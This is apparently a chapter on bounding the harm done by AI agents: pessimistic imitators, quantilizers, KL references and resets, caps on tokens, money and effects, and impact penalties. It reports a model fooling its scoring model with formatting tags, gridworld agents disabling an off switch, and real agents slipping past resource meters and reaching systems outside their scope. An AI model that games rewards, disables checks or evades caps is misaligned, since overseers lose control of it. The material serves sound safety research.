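1. The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and gives each one a weight. As it watches the demonstrator act, it shifts weight towards the models that predict the actions well.

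2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and the models above it. A smaller α keeps more models.

3. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives.

4. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

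Suppose three models remain, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Weighted average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the fault | 70% | 60% | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Consult a colleague | 30% | 40% | 30% | 33% | 30% |
| Disable the check | 0% | 0% | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Ask the demonstrator | none | none | none | none | 20% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the weighted average and disables the check 2% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.02 built on that imitator could disable it every time. The pessimistic imitator gives the action zero probability, so an optimizer under a quantile or KL budget can't raise that probability.

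The closeness result follows from step 3. As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among those that remain, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues use this to repair KL regularization. Lowering the reference's probabilities can only increase a policy's divergence from it, so every policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrator. A quantilizer's harm rate is at most the demonstrator's rate divided by q.

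If the models disagree completely, the reference gives every action zero probability, and any policy that acts has an infinite divergence from it. The optimizer therefore needs the option of asking instead of acting, or it might have no policy to choose. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving zero reward for any task it leaves unfinished, so that it acts whenever its budget permits.

The true model stays on the list with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is 0.01, an α of 0.0001 makes that probability at least 99%. The theorem also guarantees that requests for help eventually become rare, but with these values and ten possible actions, the imitator could ask at every step for the first 24 quadrillion steps without violating the guarantee.

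The imitator did far better in a small simulation. The demonstrator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, and the imitator had about half a million possible models of her. Averaged over 20 runs, it asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client ever quit. About three-eighths of the steps involved a recommendation, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of recommendations. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda point out that the imitator's set of models must include the true one from the start, and that they have no general method for estimating w, which the operator needs to set α.

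The list also makes the design impractical for a large model. In theory it can include every program that runs within a time limit, and no computer could track them all. A trained language model gives one set of probabilities, with no list of the explanations behind it. In 2024 Cohen and colleagues knew of no tractable approximation with the same guarantee. They considered using several trained models as the list, but where a catastrophe was possible, they would not recommend this without a strong argument that the models covered every relevant explanation.

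### Later attempts

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a later method that combines several models. It assumes that a known number of them are safe, without knowing which. With three models, two of them safe, the sampler picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It then computes each model's probability of giving that answer, and accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest probabilities divided by the average of all three. If the three probabilities are 2%, 3% and 40%, it accepts with probability 2.5/15, or one-sixth. After R rejections it abstains.

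The sampler's risk is at most R times the average risk of the two safest models. If those models overlap by 20%, the sampler abstains with probability at most 0.9^R. With R = 30, it abstains at most about 4% of the time, but the risk can be up to 30 times that average. Adding a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise the multiplier to 3,000.

The main practical difficulty is that the overlap between models can shrink exponentially as answers get longer, so the method suits yes-or-no decisions much better than long programs. The method may also reject a brilliant answer that only one model could produce, since that model might be the unsafe one. Kalai and colleagues warn that it can't remove harms that all the models share. If the company combined models A, B and C, they could all have learned to tamper from the same training data, and the sampler would then tamper too.

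*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the sampler so that, after the last rejection, it flips a coin and either abstains or returns one of the answers it rejected. This makes the sampler more useful, but the original risk bound doesn't cover those answers, so they need a separate bound.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent can learn to earn high reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent if it can consult a mentor and apply what it learns to similar situations. The share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero over time. The guarantee concerns the agent's own performance and doesn't provide a reference policy for another optimizer.

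### Fixed, reset and missing references

Ordinary training has mostly moved towards newer references or none, rather than deliberately weaker ones. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the typical reference as a frozen snapshot of the model from after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and before any reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the reference can also be an earlier checkpoint from the reinforcement learning itself.

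A frozen reference can slow learning. In NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the KL penalty increasingly dominated the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained, usually when its scores stalled or fell. One such reset restored the coding score after a sharp drop. The finished model improved by 14.7% on mathematics and 13.9% on coding, but the recipe also included new data and other changes, so the gains can't all be attributed to the resets.

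Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared the options more directly in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The first three rows of the table show how often the model won against reference answers, and the last two show its accuracy on school mathematics.

| Task and model size | Before | No penalty | Fixed reference | Reset reference |
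|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1 billion | 17.8% | not reported | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | not reported | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| General instructions, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% |
| Mathematics, rule-based scoring, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | not reported |
| Mathematics, scored by another model, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | not reported |

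Resetting helped a lot in some cases and not at all in others. Dropping the penalty worked when a fixed rule checked the answers, but accuracy collapsed when another language model scored them. In similar runs, the trained model fooled the scoring model with extra brackets and formatting tags.

Resets also loosen the limit in a way that a log of the KL penalty would not show. With a KL penalty, as before, the best policy in the first round is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). Using that policy as the next reference multiplies by exp(r/β) again, so after i rounds the result is proportional to

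π₀ · exp(i · r/β)

Optimizing the same reward for i rounds, and resetting the reference to the latest policy after each one, produces the same policy as a single round with a penalty of β/i towards the original reference. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.217, one round can make an action up to 100 times as likely, two rounds 10,000 times and three rounds a million times. After the third round, model B's bound on harm reaches 100%, although β never changed. An operator who resets the reference should therefore measure the policy's total departure from the last reference whose harm rate they measured.

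Ackermann and colleagues found that lowering β alone did not help as much as resets. They think long training between resets leads the model to answers that the reward model scores more accurately. Their preferred method encourages this directly by penalizing large gradients, and it beat the KL penalty on every task in the table on which they tried it. But it doesn't limit how far the policy moves from its reference, so it provides no version of the p/q bound.

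A commenter on Jermyn's post suggested something similar to resets, in which a model learns from its own outputs so that its standard of good work slowly rises. This did not reassure Jermyn, because he could imagine a continuous path from a median human to a very dangerous model.

According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty, and with it the reference model, for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilize training. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, argue that a fixed reference permanently ties the model to an old starting point, and that clipping can keep training stable without one. But clipping restrains each update relative to the latest policy, so many small updates can add up to a large departure from the starting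 point.

They also trained one model with three combinations of reward scale and penalty. The combination with the strongest penalty relative to the reward learned most slowly and finished with the lowest accuracy. Even that combination allowed the odds of a rewarded answer to rise by a factor of up to e²⁰⁰, a limit far too loose to bound the probability of a rare harm.

A more cautious reward model may reduce the need for a reference policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that removing the KL penalty made results much worse with an ordinary reward model but improved them with one trained to be pessimistic. The operator then has to trust the reward model's pessimism instead of a known reference.

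### Experiments with stronger references

Most experiments on reference strength test whether a stronger reference helps, so they give only indirect evidence of what is lost with a weaker one. They mainly use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers with a KL penalty built into the formula. *Pre-DPO* (2025) used an already optimized model as the reference and raised the two scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, by averages of 2.5 and 2.8 points.

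*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tried references from different model families. A version of Mistral 7B scored 16.25 on AlpacaEval 2 with its own starting version as the reference, 20.25 with a stronger model built on the same base, and 15.37 with the much stronger Llama 3 70B. Tulu 2, a relative of the Llama models, scored 10.46 with its own starting version, 11.17 with Llama 3, and 7.85 with the stronger Mistral, which was worse than no training. The paper suggests that a reference must resemble the model being trained to be useful.

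By these results, going back to the weaker, original reference would lower the score by 4 points for Mistral and 0.7 for Tulu. The score of 20.25 was just below the stronger Mistral's own 20.55, so much of the gain may have come from copying the reference.

The best penalty coefficient, β, rose from 0.01 or 0.02 with the original reference to 1.0 with a suitable stronger one. A much tighter limit therefore worked best with the better reference on performance grounds alone, and safety also requires a tighter limit when p rises. But the test measured average quality, so a β of 1.0 might still be too loose to prevent a rare harm.

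## Absolute caps on resources

No quantile or KL budget makes model D safe enough for the company, and keeping model B as the reference gives up some of what D can do. The company could instead let D work under fixed caps, such as $100, one hour and access to one code repository per task. But a cap prevents a harm only if causing that harm takes more than the cap allows. If D can switch off a safety check with one command, a $100 cap won't prevent this, and the company has to deny D permission to run that command. Caps on money, time and computation are more useful against harms that take long, expensive work, such as breaking into a well-defended network.

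### What each meter misses

| Cap | Who meters it | What escapes the meter |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, usually in tokens | The model's provider or the harness | Calls to other models, and programs that the agent starts on ordinary computers |
| Running time | The operating system | Jobs that continue after the agent stops, and work that other agents do in parallel |
| Money | The billing service | Free services, late bills, and spending from someone else's account |
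| Output length | The program that passes on the output | Files that the agent writes elsewhere, and short commands that start large programs |
| Number of actions | The harness | Long scripts that count as one action |
| Permissions | The access-control system | What people or other programs do at the agent's request |
| Network reach | The firewall | Permitted sites that forward requests to forbidden ones |

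A cap on one resource can leave another almost unlimited. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), web agents with added memory or skill modules used more tokens in 10 steps than a plain agent used in 15, because the modules made model calls that didn't count as steps. Token counts also leave out some spending, such as the fees for web searches and domain look-ups that made up a substantial part of the cost of several security-agent runs in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026).

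Even without such extras, token counts are a poor guide to spending. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the usage of coding agents at one model's list prices. At low thinking effort, input that the provider had stored from earlier turns and sold at a discount made up 90% of the tokens but only 27% of the cost. The agents' output was less than 4% of the tokens but 54% of the cost.

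A time limit allows more computation on faster hardware. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a 3.3-hour limit on one software benchmark corresponds to about 7.3 million tokens. On servers twice as fast, the same limit would allow nearly 15 million.

Agents in 2026 reached systems outside their permitted scope, so a cap is only as reliable as its enforcement. The company should keep the meter where the agent can't alter it, for example by giving the agent a prepaid account with no overdraft.

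Telling an agent its budget is no substitute for enforcing a cap. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) tested the two separately on coding agents and found that, under an enforced cap, a sentence stating the budget had no more effect than a sentence with no content. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports a similar check on two tasks, where agents with an enforced cap of 115,000 output tokens passed 1 run in 8. When the researchers doubled the cap but left the old figure in the instructions, the agents passed 4 runs out of 4.

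### Limits written into the goal

Designers can also try to give the system a goal that needs only limited effort. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, shows why this is harder than it looks. In its example, taken from a Disney cartoon, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick gets a utility of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1pm, and 0 otherwise. This goal concerns a single cauldron, has a deadline, and has a maximum score that the broomstick might reach with one trip to the well.

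But a broomstick that maximizes expected utility is never certain that the cauldron is full, since its camera or memory could be faulty. Suppose it starts with a doubt of 1 in 1,000 and each extra bucket halves that doubt. Its expected utility rises from 0.999 to 0.9995, then to 0.99975, and so on. Because another bucket always increases its expected utility, it keeps adding them and floods the workshop. Similarly, an agent rewarded for a working repair could spend its entire $100 repeating tests it has already passed. This is merely wasteful while the cap holds, but the agent would also gain a little by getting around the cap.

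Arbital's remedy is to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. Beyond that threshold, more effort doesn't make a plan better. However, flooding the workshop also passes this test, and the rule doesn't cover anything that happens after 1pm. If the system picked among acceptable plans in proportion to their probability under the reference policy, it would be a quantilizer, and floods would stay rare if they were rare under that policy. Every part of the system also needs a similar limit, because a subroutine that improves its use of memory "as far as possible" would have the original problem.

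Arbital's *Limited AGI* adds that more resources and intelligence help with almost any goal, so designers would have to suppress the search for them in many places. Designers also can't easily remove one dangerous skill from a system whose skills all come from the same general abilities.

An outside cap and a limited goal can support each other. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent maximizes its reward for the current episode only, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. The agent can't affect the outside world until the episode is over, when it can no longer earn reward for that episode. It therefore has nothing to gain from power outside the room, however capable it becomes.

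The proof covers the agent's behaviour only in the limit of long experience. It also assumes that any accurate world model that would give the agent goals outside the room uses more memory than the true model, so a penalty on memory rules it out. No computer could run the algorithm as written. The design would also be of little use to the software company, whose agent has to change systems outside the room. Because the operator gives the reward, the agent benefits from any answer that convinces the operator, even a wrong one.

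### Limiting the output to a few bits

A cap on output is closely related mathematically to the quantile budget. A quantilizer scores about as well on the proxy reward as a perfect optimizer limited to log₂(1/q) bits of output, give or take a constant number of bits. For q = 0.01, log₂(1/q) is about 6.6 bits.

1. An optimizer limited to n bits has at most 2ⁿ messages to choose from. Suppose the reference policy gives each of them a probability of at least 2^(−n−c), for some constant c. Then the best message alone makes up at least that fraction of the reference's behaviour, so a quantilizer with q = 2^(−n−c) picks only actions that score at least as well.

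2. Now draw a long list of actions from the reference policy with a fixed random-number generator. About one in every 1/q of them belongs to the best fraction q, and the optimizer can output the position of one that does. With 7 bits it can choose among 128 actions, and the chance that at least one is in the top 1% is 72%. With 10 bits it can choose among 1,024, and the chance is over 99.99%.

The first half assumes that the reference policy gives short messages a reasonably high probability. If it doesn't, c can be so large that the result means little. The second half assumes that the receiver can rebuild the list, which requires a copy of the reference policy. The optimizer must also know which message is best, however much computation that takes.

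The equivalence concerns scores, not risks, so it doesn't make quantilizers as weak a safeguard as a cap on output appears to be. An optimizer that sends free-form commands has no bound like the quantilizer's p/q, because a harmful command may be only a few bits long. If its n-bit message can only name a position in a freshly drawn list of the reference's own attempts, the risk is again bounded, by 2ⁿp.

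Quantilizing also requires many attempts per task, whereas a cap on output doesn't limit the computation done before the message. Real output caps are far looser than a typical quantile budget. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can convey up to 16.6 bits per token, so a cap of 1,000 tokens allows up to 16,600 bits. A few bits can also do more when the receiver is more capable, since choosing among 128 of model D's attempts may achieve far more than choosing among 128 of model A's.

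### What the same allowance buys later

A fixed sum of money buys more capability as prices fall. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined archived prices with the number of tokens that models used on benchmarks. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the lowest price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, $100 buys what cost $500 to $1,000 a year earlier. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. A spending cap therefore loosens fastest for the most demanding work, which may include the harms that require the most skill.

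A limit on tokens can loosen even faster than a limit on spending. In an example from Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million with a newer model that December. Token use fell more than eightfold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each token was more expensive.

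Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds no clear trend in the price of a completed task. The estimated change is a rise of 36% a year when the regression window starts in April 2025, a rise of 120% a year when it starts in September 2025, and a fall of 38% a year when it starts in March 2026. All three margins of error include both rises and falls.

This is weak evidence against a rapid decline. Zhu had token counts from only one point in the summer of 2026 and applied them to the earlier months. An Epoch AI study estimated a 13-fold fall a year, but Zhu's data covered only 14 of the 87 models that study had found to be the cheapest way to reach some level of performance. Zhu accepts that the data can't test that estimate. An operator setting a safety limit should plan for the faster decline, because an agent that can choose its own tools can use the cheapest option.

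Zhu's results are clearer for the capability-adjusted price per token, which fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, while the prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7%. The difference came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price. A dollar cap therefore loosens mainly when the operator changes models, which is also when p may jump.

If the agent spends its allowance on repeated attempts, lower prices directly increase the risk. At $1 an attempt, $100 buys 100 attempts from the reference policy, and the best of them is harmful with probability at most 100p. At 10 cents an attempt, the bound rises to 1,000p. For model B, the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, although neither p nor the cap has changed.

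The company would have to cut the allowance from $100 to between $10 and $20 after a year to keep its buying power constant. But Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the most advanced models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The reduced allowance might soon be too small for the newest model to finish any work.

### Successive models under one token cap

AISI tested successive models on hacking tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model has an 80% chance of completing it. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a nearly sixfold increase per year under the same cap.

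With a higher cap of 50 million tokens, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper, and the estimated horizon for the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI kept the lower cap partly because the models otherwise succeeded so often that it could no longer calculate a horizon.

Testing a model under the low cap underestimates what it can do at its best. The capped score is more informative for an operator who enforces the same cap in use, provided the agent has the same tools and can't get more tokens elsewhere.

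McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations at matched allowances on six benchmarks. Later generations could solve more tasks on all six, and on four they also used fewer tokens for the tasks they solved. But AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set.

### Totals across copies

If 30,000 agents may each spend $100, together they may spend $3 million. Small risks also accumulate across runs. An attack that succeeds in 1 of 10,000 runs under the cap has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 30,000 independent runs.

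Agents can also create more agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that delegate hours of work to others. Suppose each agent may start ten more, and every new agent receives its own $100. After three rounds of delegation, there are 1,111 agents with a combined $111,100. The company can prevent this by making each agent fund its helpers from its own allowance. It also needs a ceiling on the whole account, because spending on separate tasks can still add up. But an account ceiling alone would let one agent spend everything, so the company needs the cap per task as well.

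Copies are a bigger problem if they can share their progress. An attack that takes 30 million tokens doesn't fit into a run of 2.5 million, but 12 runs could complete it if each left notes for the next. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting an allowance among separate attempts helped least on tasks in which the agent changes a lasting environment, such as software work. Clearing or reviewing what agents leave behind therefore makes the per-run cap more effective.

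### What caps cost in usefulness

AISI reports that in its hacking tests, each doubling of the token allowance added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each halving takes about that many away. Success on other work depends much less on the allowance. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models far more tokens than evaluators normally allow, and let them submit answers repeatedly.

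| Benchmark | Usual allowance (tokens) | Larger allowance (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

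The two largest gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. This evidence suggests that a cap of 16,000 tokens would barely reduce a medical chatbot's performance, but that even a cap of 1 million would greatly reduce a mathematics assistant's.

Tighter caps lower agents' success rates more. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, agents solved between 63.0% and 82.4% of coding tasks, depending on the cap. Enforcing a cap reduced the tokens used per solved task by 91% and the success rate by 20 percentage points, which could be a good trade for an operator with many easy tasks.

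A cap slightly below what a task needs can be much less efficient than a higher one. With 115,000 output tokens, one of the power-electronics agents passed only 1 of 48 runs that involved building a simulation, because it used up its allowance before writing anything. With 230,000 tokens, it passed 32 of 62. Doubling the cap also cut the energy used per solved task by a factor of 8 to 14, because far fewer runs ended without a result.

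Some of this loss comes from agents that track their budgets badly. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), the harness stopped many runs at 5 million tokens, and some of those agents produced much better results when the researchers let them continue. In the power-electronics tests, telling an agent how much budget remained helped it stop in time. But a higher cap would not have helped one agent in *Agent in a Bottle*, which stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens unused after finding 49 items in a set of millions.

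Using more tokens often improves results only slightly, if at all. In *BeyondSWE* (2026), coding success rose with token use at first, then flattened or declined as agents repeated searches and failed repairs. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, the number of tokens needed to gain one more point rose about tenfold as agents approached their best scores. *Beyond Success Rate* found that larger budgets helped agents attack systems, but that the agent that was best at investigating attacks used about a tenth as many tokens as some weaker ones.

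How much a cap reduces performance also depends on the agent's design. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) compared two agents under limits of 10 to 50 decisions. The ordinary search agent solved between 31% and 39% of tasks at every limit, so a cap of 10 reduced its performance very little. An agent that processed its search results with programs did slightly worse than the ordinary one at 10 decisions, but its success rate was 12 to 13 percentage points higher at 30 to 50.

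An operator can estimate how much a cap would lower an agent's success rate before imposing it. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) took completed runs and counted a success only if it had used no more tokens than a hypothetical limit. Repeating the count at many limits gives an estimated success rate for each. The original runs need a generous allowance, because a run cut off by a tight cap doesn't show whether the agent would have succeeded with more tokens. An agent that knows about its cap may also work differently.

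The same runs can help with safety. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, distinguishes a model's score at a fixed expenditure from the smallest expenditure that reaches a fixed score. An operator can use the first measure to judge how well a model does useful work at a given expenditure, and the second to find how much a harmful task requires. The best cap is high enough for most useful work but too low for the harmful task.

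In AISI's tests, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, when allowed fewer than 30 million tokens. A cap of 16 million would have prevented that attack and, judging by the SWE-Bench Pro result, barely reduced success on software repairs. But 30 million is less than twice that cap, and in Epoch AI's example the tokens needed for the same mathematics score fell more than eightfold in eight months.

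## Absolute caps on effects

A resource cap allows larger effects as agents become more efficient. An effect cap limits the effects directly, no matter how few resources the agent uses. The company could let its agent change at most 50 database records, move at most $200 and contact at most three people per task.

### Counting records, money and people

Such a cap is easy to enforce when every change passes through one system. The database can reject the 51st change, and the bank can reject a payment that would exceed $200.

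A cap protects best when it limits the harm itself. If the company is worried about losing money from one account, a $200 cap on payments limits that loss to $200 per task for any model. The number of changed records is a much poorer measure of damage. Suppose one record in a table of 10 million switches off the automatic checks. An agent that changed 50 records at random would change that one about once in 200,000 tasks, but an agent that understood the system could change it every time.

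Counts also miss indirect effects. One wrong price can cause other programs to send thousands of wrong invoices, and an agent can use one email to persuade a manager to do what the agent has no permission to do. An agent that only copies customer data changes no records. The company can set the cap to zero for records that control its checks, but only for those it has identified. Arbital's *Low impact* calls a list of things to leave alone a blacklist, which becomes less reliable when an AI gains the ability to affect something new.

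### From a count to a general measure

Researchers have therefore looked for an impact measure that needs no such list. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) calls the difficulty of defining one that works across many settings a major obstacle. A general cap needs a baseline to compare the world with, a measure of distance from it, and a limit on the total distance.

Most published designs set a price instead of a ceiling. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent maximizes

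task reward − β · distance from the baseline

A penalty on impact allows changes that the task requires. An agent that has to make an omelette can still break eggs if the reward is large enough, but it will walk around a vase if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the value of the time saved. However, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any amount of impact, and a more capable agent may find plans that earn such a reward.

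A penalty works as a cap only if the reward is limited. If a plan's total reward must be between 0 and 1 and doing nothing carries no penalty, no plan with a total penalty above 1 can beat doing nothing. An operator can also impose a cap directly by rejecting every plan whose total distance exceeds it.

### What to compare the world with

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, but this also counts changes that would have happened anyway, which can lead the agent to prevent them. This is called interference. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. With a starting-state baseline, agents using either of the two main distance measures described below removed the sushi to stop the person from eating it, because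 eating it is irreversible.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted. It removes the reason to interfere but gives the agent a reason to offset, which means to cancel an effect after collecting the reward for it. In another test, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase that would fall off a belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the penalty keeps growing while the vase is intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

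The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for saving the vase and has no reason to break it afterwards. To include delayed effects, the agent has to predict what would happen if it acted once and then stopped, and compare that with stopping immediately.

Doing nothing is not always safe, however. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so an agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would spill it anyway. An agent halfway through moving a database could have the same problem if stopping would leave the data unusable. A better baseline would be "stay on the road" or "restore the old database", but someone would have to define it for each kind of task.

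### Relative reachability

One way to measure distance is to ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But this gives the maximum penalty to any irreversible action, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability instead measures how much access the agent has lost across all possible states. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = the highest achievable average of γᴺ

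where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 1, R is simply the highest probability of ever reaching y. If s is the actual state, s′ the baseline and |S| the number of possible states, the distance is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

The sum runs over all states y. Suppose there are 40 states, all reachable after doing nothing, and an action puts 10 of them permanently out of reach. With γ = 1, the action's distance is 10/40, or 0.25.

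The exact calculation compares all pairs of states, which is feasible only in very small simulated worlds. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative sample of states in larger ones.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random and needn't include the intended one. An action that leaves the agent about as able as before to pursue many unrelated goals probably also leaves it able to pursue the intended goal.

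Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest total reward for auxiliary goal i that the agent could still earn after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then:

- PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|
- SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)
- adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Here R is the task reward and λ is the weight on the impact penalty. The penalty includes gains as well as losses. If it included only losses, an agent about to be shut down could disable its off switch without penalty, since staying on improves its prospects for every goal.

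In an invented example, the company's agent has three auxiliary goals: a fast service, restored data and a new feature.

| Action | Fast service | Restored data | New feature | Penalty | Penalty / scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch a slow function | 9 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Delete the backups | 9 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 0.45 |

Suppose the patch earns a task reward of 0.6, and deleting the backups earns 0.9 because it frees more space. With λ = 1, the adjusted rewards are 0.55 and 0.45, so the agent applies the patch. With λ below 0.75, it would delete the backups.

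The designer can also divide each action's penalty by that of a mild reference action. If writing one line to a log has a penalty of 0.5, the patch's scaled penalty is 2 units and the deletion's is 18. A cap of 5 units per task would then allow two patches but not the deletion.

### Whether the ceiling stays fixed

The penalty and the unit both depend on what the agent can do, so a limit of five units is not absolute. For example, a stronger agent might be able to rebuild the backups from old logs and make far better use of an administrator password.

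| Agent and action | Fast service | Restored data | New feature | Penalty | Penalty / scale | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, do nothing | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak, delete the backups | 9 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 0.45 | 18 |
| Weak, obtain the password | 8 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Strong, do nothing | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong, delete the backups | 21 | 19 | 21 | 3 | 0.05 | 3 |
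| Strong, obtain the password | 35 | 25 | 35 | 35 | 0.58 | 35 |

The unit is 0.5 for the weak agent and 1 for the strong one, because the strong agent could have done more in the time it spends writing to the log. A limit of 5 units stops the weak agent from deleting the backups but lets it obtain the password. The same limit lets the strong agent delete the backups but stops it from obtaining the password.

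It is good that the measure treats the password more strictly, because the strong agent can do more with it, but treating the deletion more loosely is dangerous if the company's staff can't rebuild the data themselves. The measure uses the agent's abilities in place of people's, and the two diverge as the agent improves.

The divisor changes the scaled penalty even when the raw penalty stays the same. A penalty of 9 is 0.45 of the weak agent's scale but only 0.15 of the strong agent's. Relative reachability can also become less strict for a more capable agent. At least when γ = 1, the action with a distance of 0.25 would have a distance of zero for an agent that could restore all ten lost states.

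The company could keep using the weak agent's values after an upgrade, but those values would miss whatever only the new agent can do with the password. It would be safer to calculate both scores and use the higher one. The company could also score a fixed list of harmful actions at every upgrade and lower the permitted total if any of them now score lower. But a ceiling adjusted this way depends on the model, and it has some of the same measurement problems as a capability-indexed budget.

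### Experiments in simulated worlds

Krakovna and colleagues compared baselines and distance measures in three gridworlds, which are simple games on a board of squares. Relative reachability and attainable utility performed well in all three with the stepwise baseline. Difficulty of return, a simpler measure, failed with every baseline in the third game, where the agent had to push a box out of its way without trapping it in a corner. The researchers chose each penalty's weight from eight values using the agent's true performance, which an operator normally can't observe.

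Turner and colleagues tested their method in five gridworlds with 30 random auxiliary goals. The agent had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet that was already moving. The full method, which planned nine steps ahead, passed every test. A version that planned only one step ahead disabled the off switch, because the shutdown came later. In a separate parameter sweep, five auxiliary goals were enough for good behaviour.

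These tests also show how a tight limit can make an agent useless. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 but ended the episode, which reduced the value of every auxiliary goal to zero. The penalty then equalled the scale, so the adjusted reward was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, this reward was negative and the agent never reached the goal.

SafeLife is a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the test, called side effects a "large and unsolved problem". The agent earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells, and the side-effect score measures how much it disturbs green cells unrelated to the task.

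*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a single auxiliary goal. A neural network learned to compress what the agent saw during 100,000 random steps into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The table compares the resulting agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

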